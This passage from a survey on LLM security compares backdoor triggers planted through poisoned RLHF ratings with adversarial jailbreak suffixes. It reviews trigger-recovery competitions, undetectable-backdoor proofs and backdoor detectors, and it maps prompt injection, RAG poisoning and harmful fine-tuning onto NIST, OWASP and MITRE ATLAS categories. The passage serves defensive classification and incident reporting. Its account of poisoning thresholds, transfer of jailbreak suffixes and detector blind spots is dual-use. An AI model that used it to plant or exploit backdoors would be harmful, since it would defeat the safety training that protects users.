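The chat model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared reliably only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 conversations in this dataset. Poisoning 3% was enough if the chat model trained for twice as long or the attacker targeted a single topic, though the effect was weaker or narrower. Rando and Tramèr think an attacker may be unable to reach 5% in practice. They assumed that nobody checks the ratings and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages of training.

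These results differ from those of Souly and colleagues, who needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean data. Rando and Tramèr suggest that in RLHF the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. The two experiments used different kinds of training and planted different behaviours, so neither result refutes the other. A survey should not cite either result as the amount of data that poisoning requires in general.

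### Universality and transfer

A string is universal if it works with almost any request, and it transfers if it also works on other models. Triggers and suffixes can both be universal, but they transfer for different reasons.

Rando and Tramèr's trigger worked with prompts and topics that were not in the poisoned data. They credit this to reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce a universal backdoor. A suffix can be universal because an attacker can search for one string that works across a set of requests.

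The trigger had no effect on models trained with clean data, so it should work only in models that share the poisoned training, such as copies of the chat model or other models trained on the same ratings. Suffixes don't have this limit. Rando and Tramèr summarise *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) as finding that jailbreaks optimised on open models also work on closed ones. Someone searching for a suffix doesn't need access to the closed model's weights, and nobody needs to have tampered with either model.

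Whether a string transfers to other models is useful evidence of where it came from. If the reported string also works on models from several other companies, an ordinary weakness is a more likely explanation than a backdoor, unless those companies all trained on the same poisoned dataset. If it works on only one model, the provider learns much less, because adversarial suffixes don't always transfer.

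### What searchers found in backdoored models

Two public competitions tested whether people could recover triggers that the organisers had planted. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes one based on the RLHF attack. The organisers trained five versions of Llama 2, each with a different trigger, and poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong. For each model, teams had to submit a string that made its answers to any question as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones.

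| Strings added to the questions | Total score for the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's | −29.7 |
| Winning team's | −33.4 |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |

The second-placed team recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. On one model, the winning team found a string that beat the planted trigger, scoring −7.1 against −5.2, though the two had no tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) in common. According to the report, no other submission beat a planted trigger, but its leaderboard lists a second team at −6.0 on the same model.

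The top two teams had help that an investigator would probably lack. They compared the five models, which was informative because the models shared a base model but had different triggers. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that defenders are unlikely to have such a set. The organisers also told the teams that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor) produced a more discouraging result. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model. Each trigger made the model produce one of 100 fixed texts, with ten triggers for each text. Teams received all 100 texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

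One score measured how closely the model's output matched the fixed text. Another, called recall, measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted ones. For text *i* it was

Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ_{y ∈ Yᵢ} max_{x ∈ Xᵢ} BLEU(x, y)

Here Yᵢ is the set of planted triggers, Xᵢ is the set of submitted strings, and BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. The formula takes each planted trigger's similarity to its closest submission and averages the results.

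The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the texts but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. The team could make the model produce almost any of the texts while learning almost nothing about the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues also found that a search starting from a planted trigger could often find a similar string that worked better.

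Searchers therefore found some planted strings and many others that worked about as well. Some of these other strings may activate the planted backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often still work, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports harmful answers even when different words replaced the trigger. Others may be ordinary adversarial suffixes that would have worked without the backdoor. The winning team's string with no planted token could be either. Finding out would require testing it on a version of the model trained on clean data.

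*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) treats finding any working trigger and finding the planted one as separate problems. Any working string is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but showing that someone poisoned the model takes more evidence.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

An investigator who finds no trigger can't conclude that a model is clean. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard assumptions of cryptography hold. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any application *x* slightly into x′ so that the model h̃ reverses its decision:

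h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here 1 means approval and −1 means rejection. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from a model that the company trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of this result, which differ in what the bank can examine.

A company can hide a backdoor in any classifier it trains for a bank if the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor responds only to an input with a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key. The bank therefore can't find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

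If the bank can also examine the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. It also needs stronger assumptions, such as that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses, so a complete copy of the training data would show no sign of tampering. Under the working questions this is still poisoning, because the tampering alters the weights.

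Both proofs concern classifiers, not chatbots, and the version in which the bank sees the weights doesn't cover the long training by gradient descent that produces a language model. The result also applies only until someone sees the backdoor in use. In the simple networks, anyone who has seen one altered input next to the original can work out how to alter others.

Goldwasser and colleagues also distinguish their backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool an honestly trained model. Anyone may be able to find and exploit an adversarial example, but only someone with the key can use the backdoor. This would clearly distinguish a trigger from a suffix, but the triggers in the two competitions were not protected by a key, and teams found working strings without any secret.

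Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot get this kind of protection. Such an attacker has to teach the model, through examples, a rule for deciding which inputs are triggers. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with similar examples can learn it too. Let S be a set of labelled examples, and let B check whether the backdoor fires on input *x*. Then

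h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is the defender's own copy of the rule. It is wrong no more often than the larger of the backdoor's two error rates, for missed triggers and for false alarms. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

Kaneko's proof explicitly covers Rando and Tramèr's attack, so their annotator could not have made the trigger cryptographically hard to reconstruct. But to reconstruct it, the defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and a provider that has received one suspicious string has far fewer. The proof also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

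### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

Even an investigator with all the training data may be unable to tell whether anyone planted a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no one can distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. In one example with an image classifier, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The classifier then tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. In another, they changed no training data, but adding a tennis ball to a picture made the classifier label it "tennis ball".

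Only the hats were an attack, although both the hats and the tennis balls gave a person control over the output. In both cases, someone who looked only at the training pictures would find plausible images with correct labels. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption, stated or not. An attack that breaks the assumption gets past the defence. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look unusual inside the model, and others assume that the trigger is small or that the poisoned data lowers accuracy.

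They propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly *k* training examples contain it. The feature's strength is then the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If some natural feature is stronger than the planted one, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to worry about the planted one first. This is a sensible way to set priorities for a defence, but it doesn't show who put the feature there, which an incident report has to establish. The calculation also requires the training set and many retrained models. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models to illustrate it on a small image dataset.

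The same difficulty arises with language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. It describes "natural trojans", harmful behaviours that a model learns by accident from patterns in untampered data. These patterns caused false alarms in backdoor scanners and, in the programme's view, blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Under this report's definitions, a natural trojan is not a backdoor, because nobody planted it.

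Some adversarial suffixes may work like backdoor triggers. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) found that features from harmless datasets can act as adversarial suffixes, and that suffixes produced by jailbreak searches may contain meaningful features. If so, a suffix that looks like nonsense may activate something the model learned in ordinary training. The attacker would then be searching for an existing feature instead of creating one by poisoning the data.

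Suffixes and triggers also have a similar effect inside the model. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that jailbreaks and adversarial inputs give a harmful request an internal representation much like that of a safe one, so the changes made by safety training hardly affect it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that triggers also move the representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. Seeing this shift tells an investigator how the string defeats safety training, but not whether anyone planted it.

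Backdoor triggers and adversarial suffixes differ in what caused the weakness they exploit, even when that weakness looks the same. Rando and Tramèr's trigger did nothing in a clean model, so the poisoning caused its effect.

### What detectors could do by late 2026

Recent detectors flag backdoored models, recover triggers, detect when a backdoor is active, or check whether a given string is a trigger. Good results on one of these four tasks don't carry over to the others.

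BAIT, a scanner developed in the TrojAI programme, flags backdoored models by looking for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. In their review, Reese and colleagues report that BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. However, the backdoors in the test all produced a fixed text, and a trigger that unlocks harmful answers in general has no single text to look for. The review still describes backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

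Microsoft built a scanner that returns a ranked list of likely backdoor triggers. It looks for three signs: a backdoored model tends to reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data, its attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

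Other work addresses the problem that the Trojan Detection Challenge exposed. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier recovery methods for not showing that they find the true trigger. It also warns that a search must exclude words naturally associated with the target response, or it will report them as triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) recovered planted triggers of one and three tokens from text classifiers better than older methods, whose success varied from model to model. Finding such short triggers in classifiers is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak in a chatbot.

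A detector can also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked strings resembling the planted trigger highest, although none activated the backdoor. An investigator could use such a result to decide what kind of trigger to look for, and perhaps which part of the training data to search.

It may be easier to detect that a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes of a model's internal activity that scored above 99% on the same kind of measure as BAIT, without being given the trigger. Researchers had planted the backdoors in those models, and the signal may differ in others. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that, in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, certain internal features separated triggered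 prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

The most important task for classification is checking a string that someone already has. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, call this verification and consider it a critical stage of detection. They used reworded prompts with the same meaning and special perturbations to separate real triggers from other adversarial strings that behave like them. They tested the approach on TrojAI models and on models trained with poisoned human feedback, and describe the results as promising. This is the most direct evidence that the two kinds of string can behave differently. But the method may work less well against an attacker who planned for it than on backdoors that researchers planted for a test.

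### What an investigator can establish

Even if the provider has received the string and can reproduce its effect, the usual measurements won't show whether it is a backdoor trigger or an adversarial suffix. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoored model by its attack success rate with the trigger and its accuracy without it. A clean model with a strong adversarial suffix can score just as high on both.

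Comparisons with other models are more informative, and the provider is well placed to make them because it usually keeps earlier versions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with and without the string | Whether the string defeats safety training, and for which requests | Where the weakness came from |
| The string's effect on unrelated models | A wide effect points to a suffix | A string that works on one model could be either |
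| Its effect on an earlier version that already refused harmful requests | If that version also complies, later training did not create the weakness | If it refuses, the cause could be poisoning or an accident of later training |
| The model's weights | Signs that are common in backdoored models | Natural features can cause false alarms |
| The training record | Whether the string is in the data, who supplied it and which answers it accompanied | Tampering outside the data, and gaps in the record |

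The training record is the best evidence that someone planted the string. In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, it would show the string in prompts from a particular annotator, who preferred the harmful answer each time. That pattern would be very hard to explain as an accident. The provider could then retrain the model without those examples. If the string stopped working, the examples were probably the cause.

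Finding the string in the training data doesn't prove that an attacker planted a backdoor, because ordinary text contains many features that a search for adversarial suffixes might later exploit. A backdoor is also possible when the string is absent, since the reported string may be a variant of the trigger, or an attacker may have changed the weights without touching the data. The provider should therefore search for partial matches and check who had access to the training system.

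*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a public model whose pretraining data included a nine-token trigger that makes it switch from English to French. The developers disclosed the trigger, so there is no doubt that someone planted it. But the trigger was harmless and nobody was trying to exploit anything, so there is no attack to classify.

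### How to label a string of unknown origin

An incident report should label such a string a jailbreak, because the model's behaviour is enough to establish that. The answers to the three working questions are yes for jailbreak, no for prompt injection and unknown for poisoning. "Unknown" is better than a provisional "no", which would count the case as a clear jailbreak and make poisoning look rarer than it is. The report should also avoid the word "trigger", which implies a backdoor. "Added string" is neutral, and "adversarial suffix" is suitable once there is evidence that the string came from a search and works on a model that has not been tampered with.

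The person who uses a backdoor trigger may not be the one who poisoned the model. An annotator might poison a model by planting a trigger that leaks years later. A stranger who then types it into the chatbot is carrying out a jailbreak, but has not altered the model. The same is true of someone who searches a backdoored model and finds a different string that activates the backdoor. A report that describes the planting and the use separately can record what is known about each, even if nobody identifies the annotator.

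Before it knows where the string came from, the provider can block the string and its close variants, and train the model to refuse requests that contain them. If the string turns out to be a trigger, the provider also has to remove the poisoned examples from its training data, because the next model trained on that data could learn the same backdoor.

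## How published classifications file these attacks

A provider that reports a string of unknown origin may also want to give it a code from a public classification, so that others can match it with their own incidents. Three organisations publish classifications broad enough to cover all the attacks described so far: NIST; OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security; and MITRE, an American research corporation that works for the government. The three classifications put several of the hard cases under different headings, and academic surveys group them in other ways.

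### NIST's goals and capabilities

NIST's 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025) describes an attack by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it divides attacks mainly by the attacker's goal.

- Availability: the attacker disrupts other people's access to the system, for example by planting text that makes the model do a slow task before it answers.
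- Integrity: the attacker makes the system fail at its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants instead.
- Privacy: the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data, weights or the contents of a document collection.
- Misuse: the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

NIST counts both system prompts and safety training among these restrictions. A user who talks the shop's bot into writing a poem about pirates may therefore have carried out a jailbreak in NIST's sense, although the poem breaks no safety rule.

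The capabilities describe what the attacker can control.

| Capability | What the attacker controls | Attacks that NIST connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Some of the training examples | Data poisoning |
| Query access | The queries sent to the model | Prompt injection, prompt extraction, model extraction |
| Resource control | Documents or web pages that the model reads while in use | Indirect prompt injection |
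| Model control | The model's parameters, through a public fine-tuning API or openly available weights | Model poisoning, fine-tuning circumvention |

NIST's index of generative AI attacks has 20 entries but only 13 different identifiers, because some attacks appear under more than one heading. Four of the five headings are attackers' goals, and the fifth is supply chain attacks. Prompt injection appears under all four goals, indirect prompt injection under three, and data poisoning and backdoor poisoning under two each. NIST explains that attackers can use the same technique for different goals. For example, a planted email might harm privacy by making an assistant forward sales figures, integrity by making it summarise a contract wrongly, or availability by stopping it from using its search tool.

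The repetition helps readers who start from the damage and want to know what could have caused it, but anyone counting entries would count indirect injection three times. The identifier also doesn't include the goal. All three emails would get the same code, NISTAML.015, so an incident report should give both the identifier and the goal.

### Where NIST puts the four cases

NIST files PoisonedRAG under indirect prompt injection, among the integrity attacks, and calls the technique "knowledge base poisoning". It files Phantom there too, even though Phantom's document contains a command and PoisonedRAG's texts contain only false statements. The two share a category because both attackers have the same capability, control of a resource that the model will read, which NIST connects with indirect injection. NIST's account of the underlying weakness fits PoisonedRAG less well, because that account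 describes attackers who insert malicious instructions through a data channel.

NIST also files injected jailbreaks under indirect injection, with integrity as the attacker's goal. It says that an attacker can use a jailbreak to replace the system prompt with their own instructions. NIST lists "at least" three goals for indirect injection (availability, integrity and privacy), which leaves room for misuse as another. Misuse better describes the email that gets an assistant to write threats, since the attacker has gotten around a restriction meant to protect other people.

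NIST's term for harmful fine-tuning is "fine-tuning circumvention", which covers attacks that remove refusals or other safety measures from the model itself. The term appears in NIST's text and attack diagram but not in its index, so it has no identifier. Someone who files incidents by code would have to leave the code blank or use the code for a related attack.

NIST's categories of attacker capability can still separate two cases that the three working questions could not. The customer who strips a model's safeguards has model control, so the attack is fine-tuning circumvention. The stranger who slips harmful examples into the shop's dataset has only training data control, so that attack is data poisoning. NIST can distinguish them because it records what the attacker controls, not just where the harmful material entered. The distinction is imperfect, since the customer also chooses the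 training data. The chatbot developer whose harmless data weakened a model's refusals falls outside the taxonomy because NIST leaves out failures that involve no adversary.

NIST distinguishes backdoor triggers from adversarial suffixes by their origin. It classifies a planted phrase that works as a universal jailbreak as data poisoning, and strings found by automated search as direct prompting attacks, its term for attacks by the system's primary user. A string of unknown origin can go under direct prompting provisionally, because a user submitted it. The provider can add the data poisoning label if it finds evidence of tampering.

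### What changed between NIST's two editions

Willison criticised NIST's previous edition, which has 2023 in its number but came out in January 2024, for treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Its section on attacks by the user was headed "Direct Prompt Injection Attacks and Mitigations". In the 2025 edition, the corresponding heading is "Direct Prompting Attacks and Mitigations".

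The 2025 definitions under the new heading are narrower. A direct prompting attack is any attack that the primary user carries out through queries. Direct prompt injection is the subset in which the user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones, such as the operator's system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to bypass restrictions on the model's output. Jailbreaks and direct injections can therefore overlap without either category containing the other. The definition of direct prompt injection resembles Willison's test of whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted text, but the similarity is not evidence that the criticism caused the change.

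NIST did not apply the new wording everywhere. The section on direct prompting attacks has the identifier NISTAML.018, which the index still lists as "Prompt Injection". The discussion of defences also uses "direct prompt injection" for attacks that safety training and output filters are meant to stop. Under the 2025 definitions, the grandmother story is not a prompt injection if the model has no system prompt, even though its code has that label in the index.

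The 2025 edition also removed the "abuse violations" heading from indirect injection, where the 2023 edition had listed it alongside availability, integrity and privacy. Misuse is, however, now one of the four general goals. A survey that combines data coded under the two editions should therefore recode the injected jailbreaks rather than assume the headings match.

### OWASP's 2025 entries

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks for people who build applications on language models. Each edition numbers the entries by rank.

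OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection as a vulnerability in which prompts change the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. It treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection that makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The grandmother story, the injected jailbreak and the adversarial suffix therefore all belong under LLM01, which lists an adversarial suffix among its example scenarios.

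OWASP says developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks requires continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. An operator who rents a model can add the safeguards but usually has to wait for the provider to update the model. The operator can't tell from the code LLM01 alone which of these repairs an incident needs.

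Poisoned documents could go under three OWASP entries. In one LLM01 scenario, an attacker modifies a document in a RAG collection so that instructions in it alter the answer. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers the manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers weaknesses in how a RAG system stores and retrieves information, and lists data poisoning as a risk. PoisonedRAG fits LLM08 best, because its texts contain no instructions and don't change the model. LLM04 is harder to rule out than it should be, because OWASP includes embedding data in the definition but describes the danger as tampering with training data.

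LLM04 is the natural place for harmful fine-tuning and for planted backdoors, which OWASP mentions by name. Most of its advice, such as vetting data vendors and tracking where data came from, is for an operator who wants to keep bad data out. This suits the shop with the tampered dataset but offers little help against a customer who wants to remove the safeguards, because that customer would be checking their own data.

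### What OWASP changed in August 2026

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on August 3, 2026. The software vendors Respan (2026) and Invicti (*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026) describe how the entries changed.

Both vendors report that the entry on data and model poisoning, renumbered LLM05, now includes "fine-tuning subversion". According to Respan, this means using the tuning process to remove safety behaviour or install targeted triggers. A customer who removes a model's refusals and an attacker who plants a backdoor during fine-tuning therefore get the same code, although NIST has separate terms for these attacks.

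Attacks on document collections can fall into three categories. Respan describes LLM05 as covering poisoning wherever a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, which includes RAG. Vector and embedding weaknesses are now LLM09, and Invicti reports that this entry's scope hasn't changed since 2025. Respan distinguishes these weaknesses from prompt injection because attacks on them exploit similarity search instead of the model's tendency to follow instructions, and notes that many succeed when the retrieved text contains no instructions. Instructions planted in a document collection or an agent's memory still count as prompt injection.

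By these descriptions, a planted command belongs under LLM01, and a planted false statement belongs under LLM05, LLM09 or both. This separation is more useful for choosing a defence than NIST's arrangement, because the screening model that caught planted instructions missed nearly all of CorruptRAG's false statements. LLM05 and LLM09 are harder to tell apart. PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition fits LLM09 and its false content fits LLM05, so recording only one would leave out half of the attack.

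The category numbers also change between editions. Respan's comparison of the three editions shows that poisoning was LLM03 in 2023, LLM04 in 2025 and LLM05 in 2026. In the 2026 edition, LLM04 covers supply chain risks and LLM08 covers exposure of hidden context, such as a system prompt. An incident report that gives "LLM04" without a year could therefore refer to a poisoned dataset or to an unsafe component from a supplier.

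The 2026 edition is also the first whose ranking uses incident data. Respan and Invicti report that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to classify. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking's weight on this data and three quarters on a vote by practitioners. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten by number of incidents. OWASP's project leaders attribute the low count to good defences, which they think keep many exploits out of public databases.

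The way people sorted the incidents may also have affected the count. OWASP's list includes causes, such as prompt injection, and consequences, such as disclosure of sensitive information. It also includes conditions that make an attack worse, such as "excessive agency" (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs). The email that makes an assistant forward sales figures fits all three. If each incident got only one code, the number of prompt injections would depend on whether the person sorting them looked first at the cause, the damage or the permissions.

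### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems by tactic (the attacker's aim at a given stage) and technique (the way of achieving it). Tactics include gathering information about a target and preparing resources for an attack. MITRE links them to the tactics in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. An incident can involve several techniques, so someone using ATLAS to classify it doesn't have to choose just one.

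MITRE also publishes definitions of ATLAS techniques on the site of D3FEND, its catalogue of defences, though these may lag behind the latest ATLAS release. They divide poisoning a document collection into two steps. *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers writing a text that users' questions will retrieve, and *RAG Poisoning* covers getting it into data that a RAG system indexes. Both definitions allow the text to contain a prompt injection but do not require one. Someone classifying PoisonedRAG can therefore record it accurately without deciding whether a false statement is an injection.

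MITRE ATLAS assigns another technique, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, when the same text reaches an agent through a tool. It covers false information or instructions placed where an agent's tool will fetch them. If someone falsifies a page of the company handbook, the technique depends on whether the assistant finds the page through a RAG index or opens it with a file-reading tool. This distinction helps whoever has to find and remove the page. To count all attacks that use poisoned documents, an analyst has to add the totals for both techniques and count any incident that used both routes only once.

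MITRE divides its technique *LLM Prompt Injection* into direct, indirect and triggered forms. The direct form includes a user who injects prompts to misuse the model, for example to generate harmful content, so it overlaps with a separate technique, *LLM Jailbreak*. The grandmother story could receive both codes even when there is no system prompt to override, so the two codes together do not prove that an attack involved both failures. They are more informative when the injection is indirect, meaning that the malicious prompt arrives through a separate data source, such as a website. Adding the jailbreak code then shows that outside text also defeated a safeguard.

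Harmful fine-tuning is the hardest case to place in ATLAS. In PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, the references for the LLM Jailbreak entry include the paper on universal adversarial suffixes and another on undoing Llama 2's safety training through fine-tuning. This suggests that MITRE classifies jailbreaks by their goal and includes those that alter the model's weights, but a reference list is weak evidence of what an entry covers.

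The alternative is MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, which covers altering a dataset or its labels to plant a vulnerability in the models trained on it. MITRE says a backdoor trigger later activates that vulnerability. Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator fits this description closely. A model that has lost its refusals fits less well because it misbehaves without a trigger. MITRE has a separate technique for inserting the trigger, so an incident report can distinguish the annotator who poisoned the ratings from a stranger who later used the trigger phrase.

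### How the cases compare

The table distinguishes a customer who removes safeguards from a stranger who tampers with a dataset, and a backdoor trigger from an adversarial suffix. Some cells follow an example or explicit statement by the publisher, while others apply a published definition to a case the publisher doesn't discuss. The 2026 column relies on the vendors' descriptions.

| Case | NIST, 2025 | OWASP, 2025 | OWASP, 2026 | MITRE ATLAS |
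|---|---|---|---|---|
| False document without instructions | Indirect prompt injection | LLM08, possibly LLM04 | LLM05, LLM09 or both | Retrieval Content Crafting and RAG Poisoning |
| Jailbreak carried by injected text | Indirect prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Indirect prompt injection and LLM Jailbreak |
| Customer fine-tunes away the safeguards | Fine-tuning circumvention, with no identifier | LLM04 | LLM05 | Probably LLM Jailbreak |
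| Stranger tampers with a customer's dataset | Data poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Poison Training Data |
| Jailbreak backdoor planted in training | Data poisoning, specifically backdoor poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Poison Training Data and a trigger technique |
| Adversarial suffix | Direct prompting attack | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM Jailbreak, possibly direct injection |

The three publishers disagree most about the false document, which only NIST files under injection. They agree much more about the jailbreak backdoor, because someone altered the training data and all three have a category for that. The same backdoor would be harder for them to classify if nobody knew how it got there.

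A combined dataset can lose information even where two schemes seem to agree. NIST and OWASP both put the injected jailbreak under a form of prompt injection. But OWASP's category, LLM01, also includes direct injections and ordinary jailbreaks, so someone converting an OWASP code to a NIST one has to go back to the description of the incident. OWASP's cross-references may not solve this. OWASP says the 2026 edition expands its mappings to NIST and ATLAS, but Invicti's list of mapped frameworks includes only two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, and not the attack taxonomy, AI 100-2.

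### Where academic surveys draw the line

Some surveys of jailbreaks define jailbreaking more broadly than any of these schemes. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* counts tampering during training as jailbreaking, so it puts the trigger and the suffix under one heading. By the same reasoning, harmful fine-tuning and the injected jailbreak would also count, but PoisonedRAG would not, because it breaks no safety rule. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, lists data poisoning as one of seven families.

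Grouping attacks by goal helps readers who want to know every way a model's safeguards can fail. But it can mislead them into thinking that all poisoning is jailbreaking. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, for example, made models produce gibberish and unlocked no forbidden answers. A jailbreak survey can include poisoning attacks that defeat safety training, but it will leave out other poisoning attacks.

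Hashemi Natanzi and Tang organise their survey by life cycle and application layer instead. In this kind of arrangement, the planted backdoor goes under training, harmful fine-tuning under its own stage, the suffix under model use, and the false document under retrieval. There is no need to decide whether PoisonedRAG is an injection. But attacks with the same goal are scattered across the survey, so a reader who wants all the jailbreaks has to look in several places.

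### Disagreements about definitions

Some of these differences would remain even with a complete record of the attack. NIST and OWASP can have the same full text of the grandmother story and still disagree about whether it is a prompt injection, because their definitions differ. OWASP's definition requires only that a prompt change the model's behaviour in an unintended way, while NIST's 2025 definition of direct injection requires the user's text to be combined with instructions that are more trusted than it. Both definitions are coherent, so a benchmark can use either one if it quotes the definition and applies it to every case.

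The word "trigger" has several meanings in these classifications. NIST uses it for backdoors but also calls some adversarial prefixes and suffixes "universal adversarial triggers". In MITRE's triggered form of prompt injection, a user action or system event activates the malicious prompt. A search for "trigger" in incident records could therefore return backdoors, adversarial suffixes and delayed injections, so anyone using such a search to count backdoors needs to read the cases first.

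A wide definition also makes comparisons over time less informative. If incidents filed under OWASP's LLM01 rose by half in a year, the cause could be more data stolen from email assistants, more users trying to get forbidden answers, or both. The total would not show which safeguards were getting worse. Recording separately whether each attack defeated safety training and whether it overrode trusted instructions would make the figure much easier to interpret.

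### Differences that come from purpose

The publishers also classify attacks for different purposes. NIST aims to establish a common language for research and future standards. OWASP wants to help developers decide which risks to address first, so an entry that covers several kinds of attack can still be useful if it leads them to the right safeguards. MITRE describes an attacker's actions in enough detail for defenders to look for each one.

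These purposes explain why OWASP includes cases without an attacker. In one of its scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses a language model to improve their résumé and triggers the detection. OWASP calls this an unintentional injection. A developer faces much the same technical problem whether or not the injection is intentional, but a survey of attacks should leave this case out.

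It would also be wrong to cite all 6,639 of OWASP's classified incidents as attacks on language models. According to Respan, the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. A harm database can include accidents, which matter to a developer deciding what to fix but are not attacks.

The classifications serve different purposes and describe an incident at different levels of detail, so their codes can differ without contradicting one another. Suppose an email assistant reads a planted message, writes threats and sends them to the user's contacts. In an OWASP report, an analyst can file this under LLM01 and add excessive agency if the assistant could send mail without approval. In an ATLAS record, the analyst can list the indirect injection and the jailbreak as separate techniques. OWASP also has a Top 10 for agents, and Respan reports that OWASP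 advises readers to consult both lists when a model uses tools or keeps memories.

### When one publisher gives two answers

Other differences occur within a single scheme, so that explanation does not apply to them. OWASP's 2025 edition describes two versions of an attack in which a résumé contains malicious instructions that lead a hiring system to recommend an unsuitable candidate. It lists one under LLM01 as an example of prompt injection, and the other, in which the instructions are in hidden text, under LLM08 as an example of "data poisoning".

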